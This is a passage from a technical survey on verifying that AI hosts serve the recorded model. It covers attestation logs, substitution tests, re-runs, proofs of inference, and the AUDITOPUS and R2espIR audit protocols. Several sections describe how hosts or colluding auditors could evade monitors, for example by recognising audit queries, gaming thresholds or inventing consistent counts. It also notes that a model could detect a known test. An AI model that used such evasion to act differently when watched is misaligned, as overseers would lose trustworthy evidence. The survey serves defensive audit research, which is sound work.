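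|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had fixed 16 of them by the end. Meta had not yet fixed one low-risk finding and accepted the risk of the other four, three of them low-risk and one informational.

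Several of the faults affected the record directly. NCC Group found that an attacker could have kept using an old software image with known weaknesses indefinitely, because the app didn't check the age of the log's signature. Trail of Bits found that the app accepted old attestations, and that three other faults would have prevented researchers from listing all the images that handled user data. Meta fixed all of these. The design already had attestation and a public log when the faults were found, so a monitor shouldn't assume that a service with both is sound until somebody has tested how they work together.

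Other weaknesses come from the design. Outsiders cannot rebuild the software images from public source code, so they have to search the finished files for hidden behaviour. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) argues that open-source code and professional audits are not enough unless users can also check that a program matches its source. Trail of Bits found that the log depends on a single honest party. Bakos Lang and colleagues similarly conclude that users must trust Meta not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

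Both firms also worried about tampering with the chips. An attacker who extracted the secret key from one AMD processor could use it to imitate a genuine server. Hess and colleagues recommended strict control over which processors the app accepts, and Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible only if the log included the devices' identities. Meta's white paper now lists authorised machines among the logged items. Logging these machines keeps out a chip that a stranger has broken into elsewhere, but a dishonest Meta could still attack the authorised machines because it has physical access to them.

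### Four questions for several monitors

Apple adds the entries to its log, and Meta submits the entries that Cloudflare signs. Neither Apple nor Meta describes a way for outsiders to add an entry. If monitor B finds a dangerous fault, it can report the fault to the company or publish it elsewhere, but it cannot attach a flag to the digest of the faulty model. The monitors would still need a shared record of their own for reports, flags and approvals.

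Apple's tools let researchers check that its log is consistent, but as with any public log, people who have been shown different versions can discover this only by comparing them. The 2024 announcement names no outside operator or witness for the log. WhatsApp users depend on Cloudflare, but they can collect evidence themselves. If they turn on transparency reports, which are off by default, they can export a request's attestation with Cloudflare's signature, the time and the epoch. If the signed item is missing from the list that Cloudflare gives researchers, the report is evidence against Cloudflare, much like a receipt from a certificate log.

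If the log became unreachable and Cloudflare stopped signing, apps should start to refuse Meta's service after about 21 to 24 hours. Meta stores Cloudflare's signatures alongside the software, so servers that are already running don't need a new signature for every request. However, the app also requires a valid list of revoked items. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each signature on it expires after 24 hours, so the newest list would have 21 to 24 hours left when the outage began. Meta also couldn't introduce new software during the outage. Apple's announcement doesn't say whether devices consult the log directly or accept stored proofs, so it is unclear how long Apple's service could run without the log.

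**How fast can the company deploy a new build?** Neither company has to wait for an outside review. Meta can deploy a build once it has Cloudflare's signature, and it releases a new base image about once a week. Researchers usually get the files with the release, but they may wait about 90 days if the build contains a security fix that Meta has agreed to keep confidential. Hess and colleagues recommended a fixed maximum delay, with an independent reviewer examining any image that Meta cannot publish in time. Apple's 90-day limit leaves a similar gap between deployment and publication.

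Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. At the first release, Google reported that an external auditor had validated the design, but it left further transparency and attestation mechanisms for later. An auditor's approval of a design doesn't show what is running on a given day, so it is weaker evidence for monitors than a log their own software can check.

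### From private messages to frontier models

These records contain no evaluation results or other evidence that a model is safe. If A tests a model on WhatsApp's servers and finds no serious problem, and both A and B keep the attestations of the servers that ran the model, the log can help B establish that a later answer came from the weights A tested, but not that A's tests were good enough.

A may also have tested only one of several permitted models. WhatsApp's software accepts any model from the right part of the log that hasn't expired or been revoked, and Meta expects model entries to remain valid for months. If Meta logged two models in March, A and B could get answers from different ones in April, and both models would pass every check. Monitors would therefore need to include the model's exact digest in each report.

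A stricter audit could have the client software accept new weights only if A, B and C had signed the digest after testing the model. Since WhatsApp's log separates weights, prompts and software, urgent security fixes to the software could still be released without the monitors' signatures. The monitors would have to inspect those fixes soon afterwards, because a change to the serving software can alter the model's answers as much as a new prompt can.

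This rule would protect the public only if the software people use enforced it. Apple writes the software on its devices, and Meta writes the WhatsApp app, so either company could release an update that skips the check. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that WhatsApp's source code isn't public and that verifying the app's behaviour would take considerable work. For a frontier model, evaluators could publish their own client for businesses that query the model over the internet.

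The anonymous routing may be even more useful to evaluators than the log. In an ordinary service, a host can recognise an evaluator's account and send its queries to a special server. A relay and anonymous credentials would make that much harder. The software or the model could still detect a well-known test from its wording, but special treatment written into the software would be in an image that researchers can inspect.

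Model size is less of an obstacle here than in *Attestable Audits*, whose enclave had no GPU, because both companies now run models on protected NVIDIA GPUs. But when a large model runs on several GPUs of the generation that WhatsApp uses, data travels between them unencrypted. To protect that data, Meta relies partly on the speed of the connection and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection, so a host that wants to convince monitors should use those or similar hardware.

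A model's answers can also change without a new log entry. When WhatsApp's AI needs current information, it sends up to five short queries to outside search engines and uses the results in its answer. A and B could therefore ask the same weights the same question on different days and get different answers, even if the host did nothing wrong. WhatsApp's transparency report lists the queries and the sources the AI used, and an audit report should include them too.

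Privacy also makes it harder to study how people use a model. Both services delete requests after answering them, so a regulator could not examine a sample of conversations for dangerous help that the tests had missed. Users can export their own WhatsApp exchanges as evidence, but somebody who received help with an attack is unlikely to do so. The host of a frontier model would need to decide with its monitors what the protected software may report about misuse. Outsiders could then use the log to check that the software reports nothing more.

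## Checking that the recorded model gave the answers

Apple's and WhatsApp's records depend on hardware that a determined host could attack. Monitors who don't trust that hardware can compare samples of the model's answers, re-run some answers from the host's logs, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the recorded model produced the answers. These checks come from research on AI models, unlike the storage protocols.

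Substitution may be common among resellers. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) cites an audit of "shadow" APIs, third-party services that advertise well-known models, in which 45.83% of fingerprint checks failed. The audit used LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its replies to a few crafted questions. Some of the failures may have been false alarms, because *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMmap rejected 14.6% of honest services even in their default configuration.

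### Comparing samples of answers

A language model's answers vary, so one unexpected answer is only weak evidence that the host used a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample problem, testing whether the host's answers and those from a reference copy could have come from the same distribution.

In the version that Cai and colleagues used, the similarity k of two answers is the number of positions where both have the same token (a word or word fragment). With x and x′ as reference answers and y and y′ as the host's, the monitor estimates

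MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is an average and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If any two answers share 12 tokens on average, whichever sample they come from, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If a reference answer and a host answer share only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

To judge whether 6 is large, the monitor shuffles all the answers into two random groups of the original sizes and recalculates the value, repeating this many times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the monitor rejects the claim that the models are the same. The expected rate of false accusations against an honest host is about 5%.

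Cai and colleagues mostly simulated substitutions with open models. When they replaced a smaller model with a quantized copy, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time, which is about how often it would have accused an honest host. Differences in the software that ran the model could also produce false results. Log-probabilities, the model's scores for possible next tokens, provided stronger evidence, but many services don't return them.

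*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one paid answer from the host per prompt. The monitor generates many answers to the same prompt on its own copy of the model, scores them along with the host's answer, and notes where the host's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks over many prompts suggest that the host is running a different model.

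Monitors of a closed model have no copy of it, so their reference answers must come from the host. They could collect these answers from an attested enclave, or keep a sample of answers from the version an earlier evaluator tested. Otherwise, the tests can show only that the host's service has changed or that two of its services differ.

### Permitted changes that look like substitution

A host may have good reasons to change how it runs a model. Lu and colleagues studied coding agents, which are programs that let a model read, edit and run code. The provider of a coding agent may adjust the randomness of the answers, turn off step-by-step reasoning, add a system prompt or use an official low-precision version of the model.

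Lu and colleagues audited honest services running the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations. With reasoning switched off, both the MMD test and the rank-based test wrongly rejected the service in every audit. Collecting more data made false accusations more frequent, because the configurations produce different answers and a large enough sample will reveal any real difference. When the team compared its own measurements with the default configuration alone, the average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four.

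Monitors could widen the tolerance until every permitted configuration passes. Lu and colleagues tried this and detected the substitute in only 26.3% of the audits that involved one. They never detected the 4-bit version of Qwen, because switching off reasoning changed the agent's behaviour more than quantizing the weights did.

Their method, CertClaim, instead includes the permitted configurations in the claim. A claim is a pair (M, G), where M is the model and G is a finite list of configurations, called cells. Each cell fixes the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the provider's system prompt and added context, and the numerical precision. A service is honest if it runs M in one of these cells throughout an audit, and the auditor doesn't need to know which one.

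Lu and colleagues require two properties:

- **Validity:** the probability of rejecting an honest service is at most α, say 5%, in every cell and for every audit size.
- **Completeness:** a substitute that differs enough from every cell is rejected with high probability.

The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor runs coding tasks through the claimed model in every cell.
2. It gives the service new tasks of the same kind and measures, for example, the agent's workflow and number of calls. It also sends E types of separate test prompts, called probes.
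3. For each cell, it uses random reshuffling to calculate how often an honest service would differ this much by chance. This gives a value v₀ for the coding tasks and v₁ to v_E for the probes. The cell's combined value is min{1, (1 + E) · min(v₀, v₁, …, v_E)}.
4. It rejects the claim only if the combined value is at most α in every cell.

The factor 1 + E compensates for the extra chances to find something suspicious. With three types of probe and α at 5%, the auditor can reject the claim only if every cell has at least one value of 1.25% or lower. An honest service always falls in one of the cells, so rejecting its claim requires rejecting that cell too, which happens with probability at most α.

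A substitute passes only if a single configuration, or cell, fits all the evidence. A quantized model might write code like the original in one cell but answer the probes like the original in another. It would pass if each measure were judged by its own best-matching cell. In tests with a 4-bit version of Qwen, requiring the same cell for all measures raised detection from 66.7% to 100%.

Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models in 18 settings. The table gives the average AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen audit of an honest service. Guessing would score 0.5.

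| Substitute | CertClaim | Best of six earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Model of another family | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Another model by the same developer | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Claimed model with further training | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Quantized copy | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Claimed model merged with a sibling | 0.877 | 0.728 |

Most of the misses were merged models that behaved almost exactly like the original. CertClaim met the paper's standard for validity in all 18 settings, but that standard is lenient. A method passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-accusation rate is at most 5%, so CertClaim passed in one setting with a measured rate of 7.1%.

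For closed models such as GPT-5.4, the reference answers came from the developer's own service. CertClaim can therefore expose a reseller that substitutes another model, but if the developer substitutes a model everywhere, the reference answers change too.

Monitors could list the permitted configurations in the shared record, next to the model's digest, and require the host to add a configuration before using it. If the list omits a configuration that an honest host uses, the monitors could falsely accuse it. A very long list would help a dishonest host, because a substitute model has to resemble the claimed one under only one listed configuration. The guarantee doesn't cover a host that changes configuration during an audit, even if both configurations are listed.

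### Re-running a random sample

Monitors can also recompute individual answers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, outlines a system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. The operator of the computers keeps readable logs and gives the other side only signed hashes of them. The other side picks a random subset, and the operator must enter those logs into an isolated environment that re-runs the work and releases only an agreed result.

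The host could put the hashes in the shared record before the monitors choose their sample. It could then no longer replace a substitute model's answer with one from the recorded model. Re-running the model requires its weights, so a closed model would have to be re-run in an environment that both the host and the monitors accept.

Let p now be the fraction of answers that come from a substitute, and suppose a re-run always exposes one. A single random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching the host at least once is therefore

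1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Answers from a substitute | Chance of detection with 100 checks | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 99.997% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of random checks needed hardly depends on the size of the service. If a host substitutes 1% of its answers, 299 checks are enough to detect it, whether the host gives a hundred thousand answers a day or a hundred million. But random checks are unlikely to catch a host that substitutes only a handful of answers to chosen people.

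Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a host saves $1 million by substituting 1% of its answers, and monitors make 100 checks, a penalty of $1.6 million is just enough to deter it.

The host could also log genuine answers while sending users different ones. Monitors should therefore look up their own queries in the log, and ordinary users should be able to do the same. Cankaya proposes devices on the network cables that hash what the servers send, so the evidence doesn't depend on the host's own log.

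### Numerical noise and tolerance

Re-running the recorded model may not reproduce the original answer, even if the host is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *LLM-42* (2026) traces differences between runs to this rounding. Servers change the order of operations based on factors such as how many requests they process together. If the rounding changes one token, every later token may also change.

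The host can avoid the problem by using software that always produces the same numbers. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state always yield identical logits, the raw scores from which the system picks the next token. The Vosti software ran at speeds comparable to ordinary systems when most of the work was generating text. *CoRun* (2026) reports that, on each of three models, 32 prompts gave identical results whether run alone or in a batch. Each answer had at most eight tokens, so the test provides little evidence about longer ones.

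The checker must also draw random numbers exactly as the host does. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running models. When only one candidate token remains, Ollama doesn't draw a random number. If the checker draws one anyway, its later random numbers won't match the host's, and it may disagree with every later choice.

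If exact agreement is impossible, monitors have to tolerate some difference, but the tolerance can be narrow if the host and the checker share the random seed. *DiFR* (2025) compares the host's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed. Within 300 output tokens, it distinguished a 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999, with no added overhead for the host.

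Without a shared seed, monitors can only check whether two answers are similar in meaning, which leaves far more room for cheating. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested such a check on a small set of questions. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers to other questions. But false answers to the same question passed in 27 of 29 trials, even though the checker re-ran each question five times. More re-runs measure the distance between answers more precisely, but a false answer within the threshold still passes.

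If a check exposes a substituted answer only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ. Alimoğlu's fixed threshold caught 2 of 29 false answers, so d would be about 7%. Monitors facing a 10% substitution would then need 433 checks instead of 29 for a 95% chance of detection. A host that knows the threshold can test each false answer in advance and send only those that pass. This brings d close to zero, so adding more checks would barely help.

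If an honest host fails 1 in 45 checks, monitors who make 299 checks should expect about seven mismatches, so they cannot treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a procedure for revealing progressively more information until they can tell an error from deliberate cheating.

Alimoğlu tested a separate threshold for each answer, based on how much the re-runs varied. It detected 19 of 29 false answers and rejected no honest ones. The best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answers detected 9. The host can't aim precisely at the new threshold, because the re-runs happen after it has committed to its answer. An attacker designed to defeat this threshold still succeeded in 4 of 15 attempts. With three re-runs instead of five, the threshold wrongly rejected 3 of 15 honest answers.

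### Proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, a monitor can check an answer without having the weights or re-running the model. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights W, which plays the same role as a digest. For a prompt x, a random seed r and an answer y, the proof then establishes that

y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the exact computation. If C has entered the commitment in the record, A and B can each verify that the recorded weights produced the answer. A zero-knowledge proof establishes this without revealing anything else about the weights.

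Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, took about 526 seconds on 32 processor threads for a context of only 16 tokens. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

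By November, two systems could prove answers from much larger ones. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents one of them and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

| | Sable | FlashProve, as Solberg describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
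| What one proof covers | A whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | By default, one token, the model's top choice |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |

A proof in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving every answer would take too much time and money, but monitors can ask for proofs of a random sample. At this price, the 299 checks needed to detect substitution in 1% of answers would cost about $19.

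Sable suits open models better than closed ones, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them. Monitors requesting 299 proofs a week would reach that total in about 15 months. FlashProve avoids this leak, but it doesn't check random choices, and it would accept a reply that the host had cut short.

Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which removes the rounding problem. The host has to serve that version, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the original for 86.3% of tokens. Evaluators should therefore run their safety tests on the whole-number version.

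*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes much less computation but gives weaker evidence. The host commits to all the intermediate values in a computation. The verifier picks one output value and checks that it follows from the values and weights that feed into it. The verifier then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

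Checking isolated values didn't work well, because differences between models appeared mostly in the late layers. Checking whole paths takes the host milliseconds of extra work instead of minutes. The method aims to detect a model that behaves very differently, so a lightly altered copy may pass. It also reveals some of the model's internal values. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways to forge a computation that would pass, and all of them failed, but they only conjecture that forging one is hard.

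A host that keeps its weights secret will probably want a proof that doesn't reveal them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting about verifying AI development, notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. As with attestation, monitors would need to be able to demand proofs for answers given to the public too.

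### What several monitors add

Monitors who pool their checks can find smaller substitutions. If a host uses another model for 1% of answers, a monitor who re-runs 15 answers has a 14% chance of catching it, while twenty such monitors together have a 95% chance. Pooling can also help with statistical tests. In *CertClaim*, raising the number of rank-based probes from 400 to 1,600 increased detection of a 6-bit copy of the model Devstral from 8.3% to 91.7%. Four monitors could reach 1,600 probes by running 400 each. More probes didn't help with the models closest to the original, which this test detected at most 8.3% of the time.

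Pooling can also hide a substitution that affects only one monitor. If the host serves a different model to A alone, A's answers make up only a twentieth of the combined sample. Monitors should therefore compare their samples before pooling them. A and B can send the same prompts with the same settings and apply the MMD test to the two sets of answers. They don't need the weights or a reference copy to do this.

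| What the host serves | A's sample compared with B's | Monitors' samples compared with the public's | All samples compared with a trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model to A and another to B | Differ | At least one differs | At least one differs |
| The recorded model to A and B, a cheaper one to the public | Agree | Differ | The public's differs |
| The same substitute to everybody | Agree | Agree | All differ |

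These results assume samples large enough to reveal the difference. The monitors must also know which configuration each of them received, or they could mistake a legitimate configuration change for a second model.

More monitors also mean more chances of a false accusation. If twenty monitors each test an honest host at a 5% risk of error, the chance that at least one accuses it is 64%. Comparing every pair of monitors' samples would take 190 tests, and keeping the overall risk at 5% would mean limiting the risk in each test to about 0.026%. A simpler method is to compare each monitor's sample with the other nineteen combined, which takes twenty tests with a limit of 0.25% each.

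None of this helps if the host recognises all the monitors and gives them the recorded model. Their samples will then match one another and the reference, however many answers they collect. The host could recognise monitors by their accounts or by their requests. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a simple text classifier given ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of audits that used invented coding tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of other requests. When the tasks came from real software projects whose users also sent requests, it identified at most 1.1% of audits, about as many as by chance.

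A host can evade detection even if it recognises only some of the monitors' queries. When the host answered half of the rank-based probes with the genuine model, CertClaim's detection of the 4-bit Qwen model fell to 15%. Monitors therefore need queries that look like ordinary users' queries, and providing these is one of the aims of AUDITOPUS, a protocol for pooled audits. Re-runs and proofs are harder to evade in this way because monitors can sample from all users' answers after the host has committed to them.

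## AUDITOPUS: pooling results when some auditors side with the host

Monitors who pool their results rely on one another to report truthfully. Most of the storage protocols assume that they do. Depot can contain a client that signs contradictory entries, and a public log can tolerate some dishonest witnesses. Neither safeguard would catch a monitor who sends everybody the same invented test results, as an evaluator who depends on the host for income might.

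*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues at EPFL, 2026) presents AUDITOPUS, a protocol for this situation designed for audits of language models. It covers only audits that test whether a model that classifies people or texts treats two groups alike. Earlier work such as *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) studied how auditors can coordinate their queries, but assumed that all of them were honest.

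### Why auditors share counts

AUDITOPUS measures demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives each group a "positive" decision. The auditors choose which decision counts as positive, for instance flagging a comment as toxic. The disparity is

D = P(positive | group 1) − P(positive | group 2).

The model passes if D lies in a fair band around zero. Biswas and colleagues used a band from −0.05 to 0.05.

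A good estimate needs many realistic queries. Hospitals have patient records and employers have job applications, but each auditor's sample is small and possibly unusual, and auditors can't show their files to one another. Under AUDITOPUS, each auditor therefore queries the model with its own files and shares only four counts, (p₁, n₁, p₂, n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the queries about each group and p₁ and p₂ are the positive decisions. The auditor's local estimate is p₁/n₁ − p₂/n₂.

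Suppose monitors A and B each test a toxicity filter with 100 comments from a different forum:

| | Group 1 flagged | Group 2 flagged | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's forum | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| B's forum | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| Average of the local estimates | | | 0 |
| Summed counts | 18 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.18 − 0.42 = −0.24 |

If these 200 comments represent everything the filter handles, the true disparity is −0.24, and only the summed counts give that figure. The filter flags more comments in B's forum, whichever group they mention, and most comments about group 2 come from that forum. Demographic parity counts this as a disparity even if the comments in B's forum really are more toxic, so a bad result is a reason to investigate further but doesn't by itself prove discrimination.

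Local estimates can be very misleading. When Biswas and colleagues divided real comments very unevenly among 20 auditors, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the local estimates reached 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many auditors measured a disparity in the wrong direction.

### Two liars among twenty-two auditors

Summing the counts makes it easy to cheat. Suppose monitor C sides with the host and claims to have tested 100 comments about group 2, none of which the filter flagged. The totals become 18 of 100 and 42 of 200, so the disparity shrinks to 0.18 − 0.21 = −0.03 and the filter passes. C can make this claim without querying the model. A and B can't disprove it because they don't see C's comments, and an honest auditor might well have such a sample.

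Biswas and colleagues tried this attack on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the toxicity filter. The model flagged 20.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 43.6% of those that mentioned Muslims, a disparity of about −0.23. Twenty honest auditors shared their counts once. Each attacker claimed to have made as many queries as the honest auditor with the most, all with comments that mentioned Muslims, and reported that none were flagged. Two attackers moved the estimated disparity into the fair band, and a third pushed it above zero.

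A common defence against false reports is to replace the sum with a median, or with a trimmed mean that ignores the highest and lowest values. Both work well when honest reports are similar. Here, honest auditors have very different samples, so these methods also discard data the audit needs.

### Checking each auditor against its own past

AUDITOPUS spreads the audit over many rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. In every round, an honest auditor does the following:

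1. It picks 300 queries at random from those it hasn't used yet.
2. It sends them to the model and adds the results to its running totals.
3. It signs the totals with the round number and sends them to a few neighbouring auditors, along with the latest signed totals it has from everybody else.
4. It keeps the newest validly signed totals it has received from each auditor.
5. It works out how much each auditor's totals have grown and gives the new counts a weight between 0 and 1.
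6. It adds up all the weighted counts and calculates the disparity.

The fixed number of queries limits how much an attacker can add per round. The signatures stop auditors from altering the totals they pass on. Auditors don't repeat queries, because otherwise an auditor with a small sample would keep contributing as much as one with a large sample. In a test that allowed repeats, honest auditors arrived at −0.157 instead of −0.228.

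The weight depends on three quantities: the share of queries about group 1, and the rate of positive decisions in each group. For each of them, the auditor uses the other's past totals to predict the new count. If the history suggests a probability p, and s of m new cases fit the description, the deviation in standard deviations is

z = (s − mp) / √(mp(1 − p)).

The suspicion score S is the largest of the three deviations in absolute value, with a maximum of 8. The new counts get a weight of 1/(1 + S)². An auditor's first counts get a weight of 1 because there is nothing to compare them with. Weights stay fixed, so an attacker can't raise the weight of earlier false counts by reporting honestly later.

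The attacker in the paper's experiments starts with a neutral report of 150 queries about each group, with half the decisions positive. In the second round it may claim that all 150 decisions about group 1 were positive. The expected number based on the history is 75, so z is about 12, which the cap reduces to 8. The weight is then 1/81, so the attacker's 300 invented queries count as fewer than four.

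The method also reduces the weight of honest auditors. An auditor that deviates by one standard deviation, which often happens by chance, has its weight cut to a quarter. The method works as long as attackers deviate much more than honest auditors do.

### Results with up to 49% attackers

Biswas and colleagues tested AUDITOPUS on Civil Comments and on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies. For the biographies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to choose each person's occupation from a list of 25, and the audit compared its answers for men and women. In each experiment, 20 honest auditors worked alongside 1 to 19 attackers, and each auditor had four neighbours on average. At the end, every attacker reported an estimate of zero, and a regulator took the median of all the auditors' estimates.

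Every model in the tests was unfair. The table shows how often the audit wrongly passed it, over 380 runs per row:

| Data set and true disparity | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, −0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Bias in Bios, −0.148 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Bias in Bios, −0.063 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| Civil Comments, −0.228 | 95% | 42% | 63% | 0% |
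| Civil Comments, −0.190 | 99% | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| Civil Comments, −0.060 | 97% | 68% | 80% | 78% |

AUDITOPUS never passed a clearly unfair model, even when 19 of the 39 auditors (49%) were attackers. It reduced the estimate's average error by 78% on both data sets, compared with no defence. But attackers must remain a minority. With 21 attackers and 20 honest auditors, the regulator's median would be zero whatever the honest auditors had found.

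The last row shows the main weakness, which is that AUDITOPUS can pass a model that is only slightly unfair. This model's disparity of −0.060 is 0.010 outside the fair band, and AUDITOPUS passed it in half of the runs even without attackers, because honest auditors randomly lost enough weight to shift the estimate. With 19 attackers, it passed the model every time, though its average error of 0.028 was still smaller than that of any other method. Auditors should therefore publish the estimate itself and treat anything within a few hundredths of the limit as undecided.

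The experiments don't show whether attackers could make a fair model look unfair, which a competitor of the host might want to do.

### Attackers who plan ahead

The attackers in these tests were easy to recognise because each one recalculated its lie in every round. They also didn't coordinate, so when their combined lies pushed the estimate too far, each one tried to correct it. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who stay consistent can evade checks based on past behaviour. They argue that such attackers could no longer adapt to the honest reports, but they didn't test any attackers of this kind.

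The reply is not very reassuring, because the attackers in the one-shot test didn't adapt either. A host can measure its own model's disparity in advance and tell its allies what to claim. Suppose one ally reports 300 comments about group 2 in every round, none of them flagged. The paper's formula gives these counts a weight of 1 in the first round, 0.34 in the second and 0.67 in the eleventh. An honest auditor's typical weight is about 0.2, because real samples vary. The audit continues until the honest auditor with the most queries has used them all, so the attacker can claim about as many queries as in the one-shot test. Most of those claimed queries would count for more than honest ones, and one or two such attackers could change the verdict.

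Giving less weight to suspiciously regular reports wouldn't solve this. The attacker could invent a set of comments and answers and sample from it at random, exactly as an honest auditor would, so no check of past counts can distinguish them.

The auditors would need some evidence that the queries and answers are real. For instance, they could log a hash of every query and answer, and let a regulator confidentially inspect a random sample and rerun those queries on the model. This would expose invented answers if the model answers consistently. It wouldn't expose an attacker who chose real comments that the model was unlikely to flag.

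AUDITOPUS also assumes that auditors stay online, messages arrive reliably and everybody works in synchronised rounds. A late message does little harm, because the next one contains the full totals, but a missing auditor can matter more. If B dropped out of the two-forum example, the estimate would be 0 instead of −0.24. Somebody must also approve each auditor before the audit, or the host could enrol as many allies as it liked.

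### Can the host recognise an audit?

If the host could recognise the honest auditors' queries, it could give fair answers only to those queries and wouldn't need allies. Biswas and colleagues assume that it can't, because the queries come from the auditors' private files and look like ordinary traffic. They cite *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) in support, but that paper doesn't show that a host can't recognise audit queries. It assumes that the platform answers auditors with its real model and considers what happens if the platform changes the model afterwards. It proves that if a platform's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing queries protects against such a change better than random sampling.

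Companies have adapted to regulators' queries before. According to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public library of advertisements for scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find such advertisements, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams. Internal documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A Meta spokesperson denied that this was misleading, on the grounds that the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. Even so, the regulators' searches made the library look better than a random sample would have.

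### R2espIR: hiding the audit among other queries

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, let the host know that an audit is under way but hide which answers count. Their protocol, R2espIR, has four steps:

1. The auditor and the host agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The host answers all of them and commits to the answers with a digest.
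3. The auditor randomly selects some of the queries and retrieves the answers without revealing which ones it chose.
4. The auditor calculates the disparity from these answers.

The third step uses private information retrieval. To get the third of five answers, the auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The host multiplies each answer by the corresponding encrypted number and adds up the results without decrypting anything. The sum decrypts to the third answer, and the host never learns which one the auditor wanted. The digest lets the auditor check that the host hasn't changed its answers since the second step.

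Without this protection, a host that knows the audit queries can hide an excess disparity by falsifying very few answers. The minimum number is (|d| − ε) · n_min, where d is the true disparity, ε is the permitted disparity and n_min is the number of audit queries about the smaller group. In an audit with 400 queries divided equally between the groups, the host can hide an excess disparity of 0.01 with two false answers.

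When the audit queries are hidden, the host has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the auditor's random selection may look worse than the full set. If N_min is the number of candidates about the smaller group, the host can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by falsifying

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

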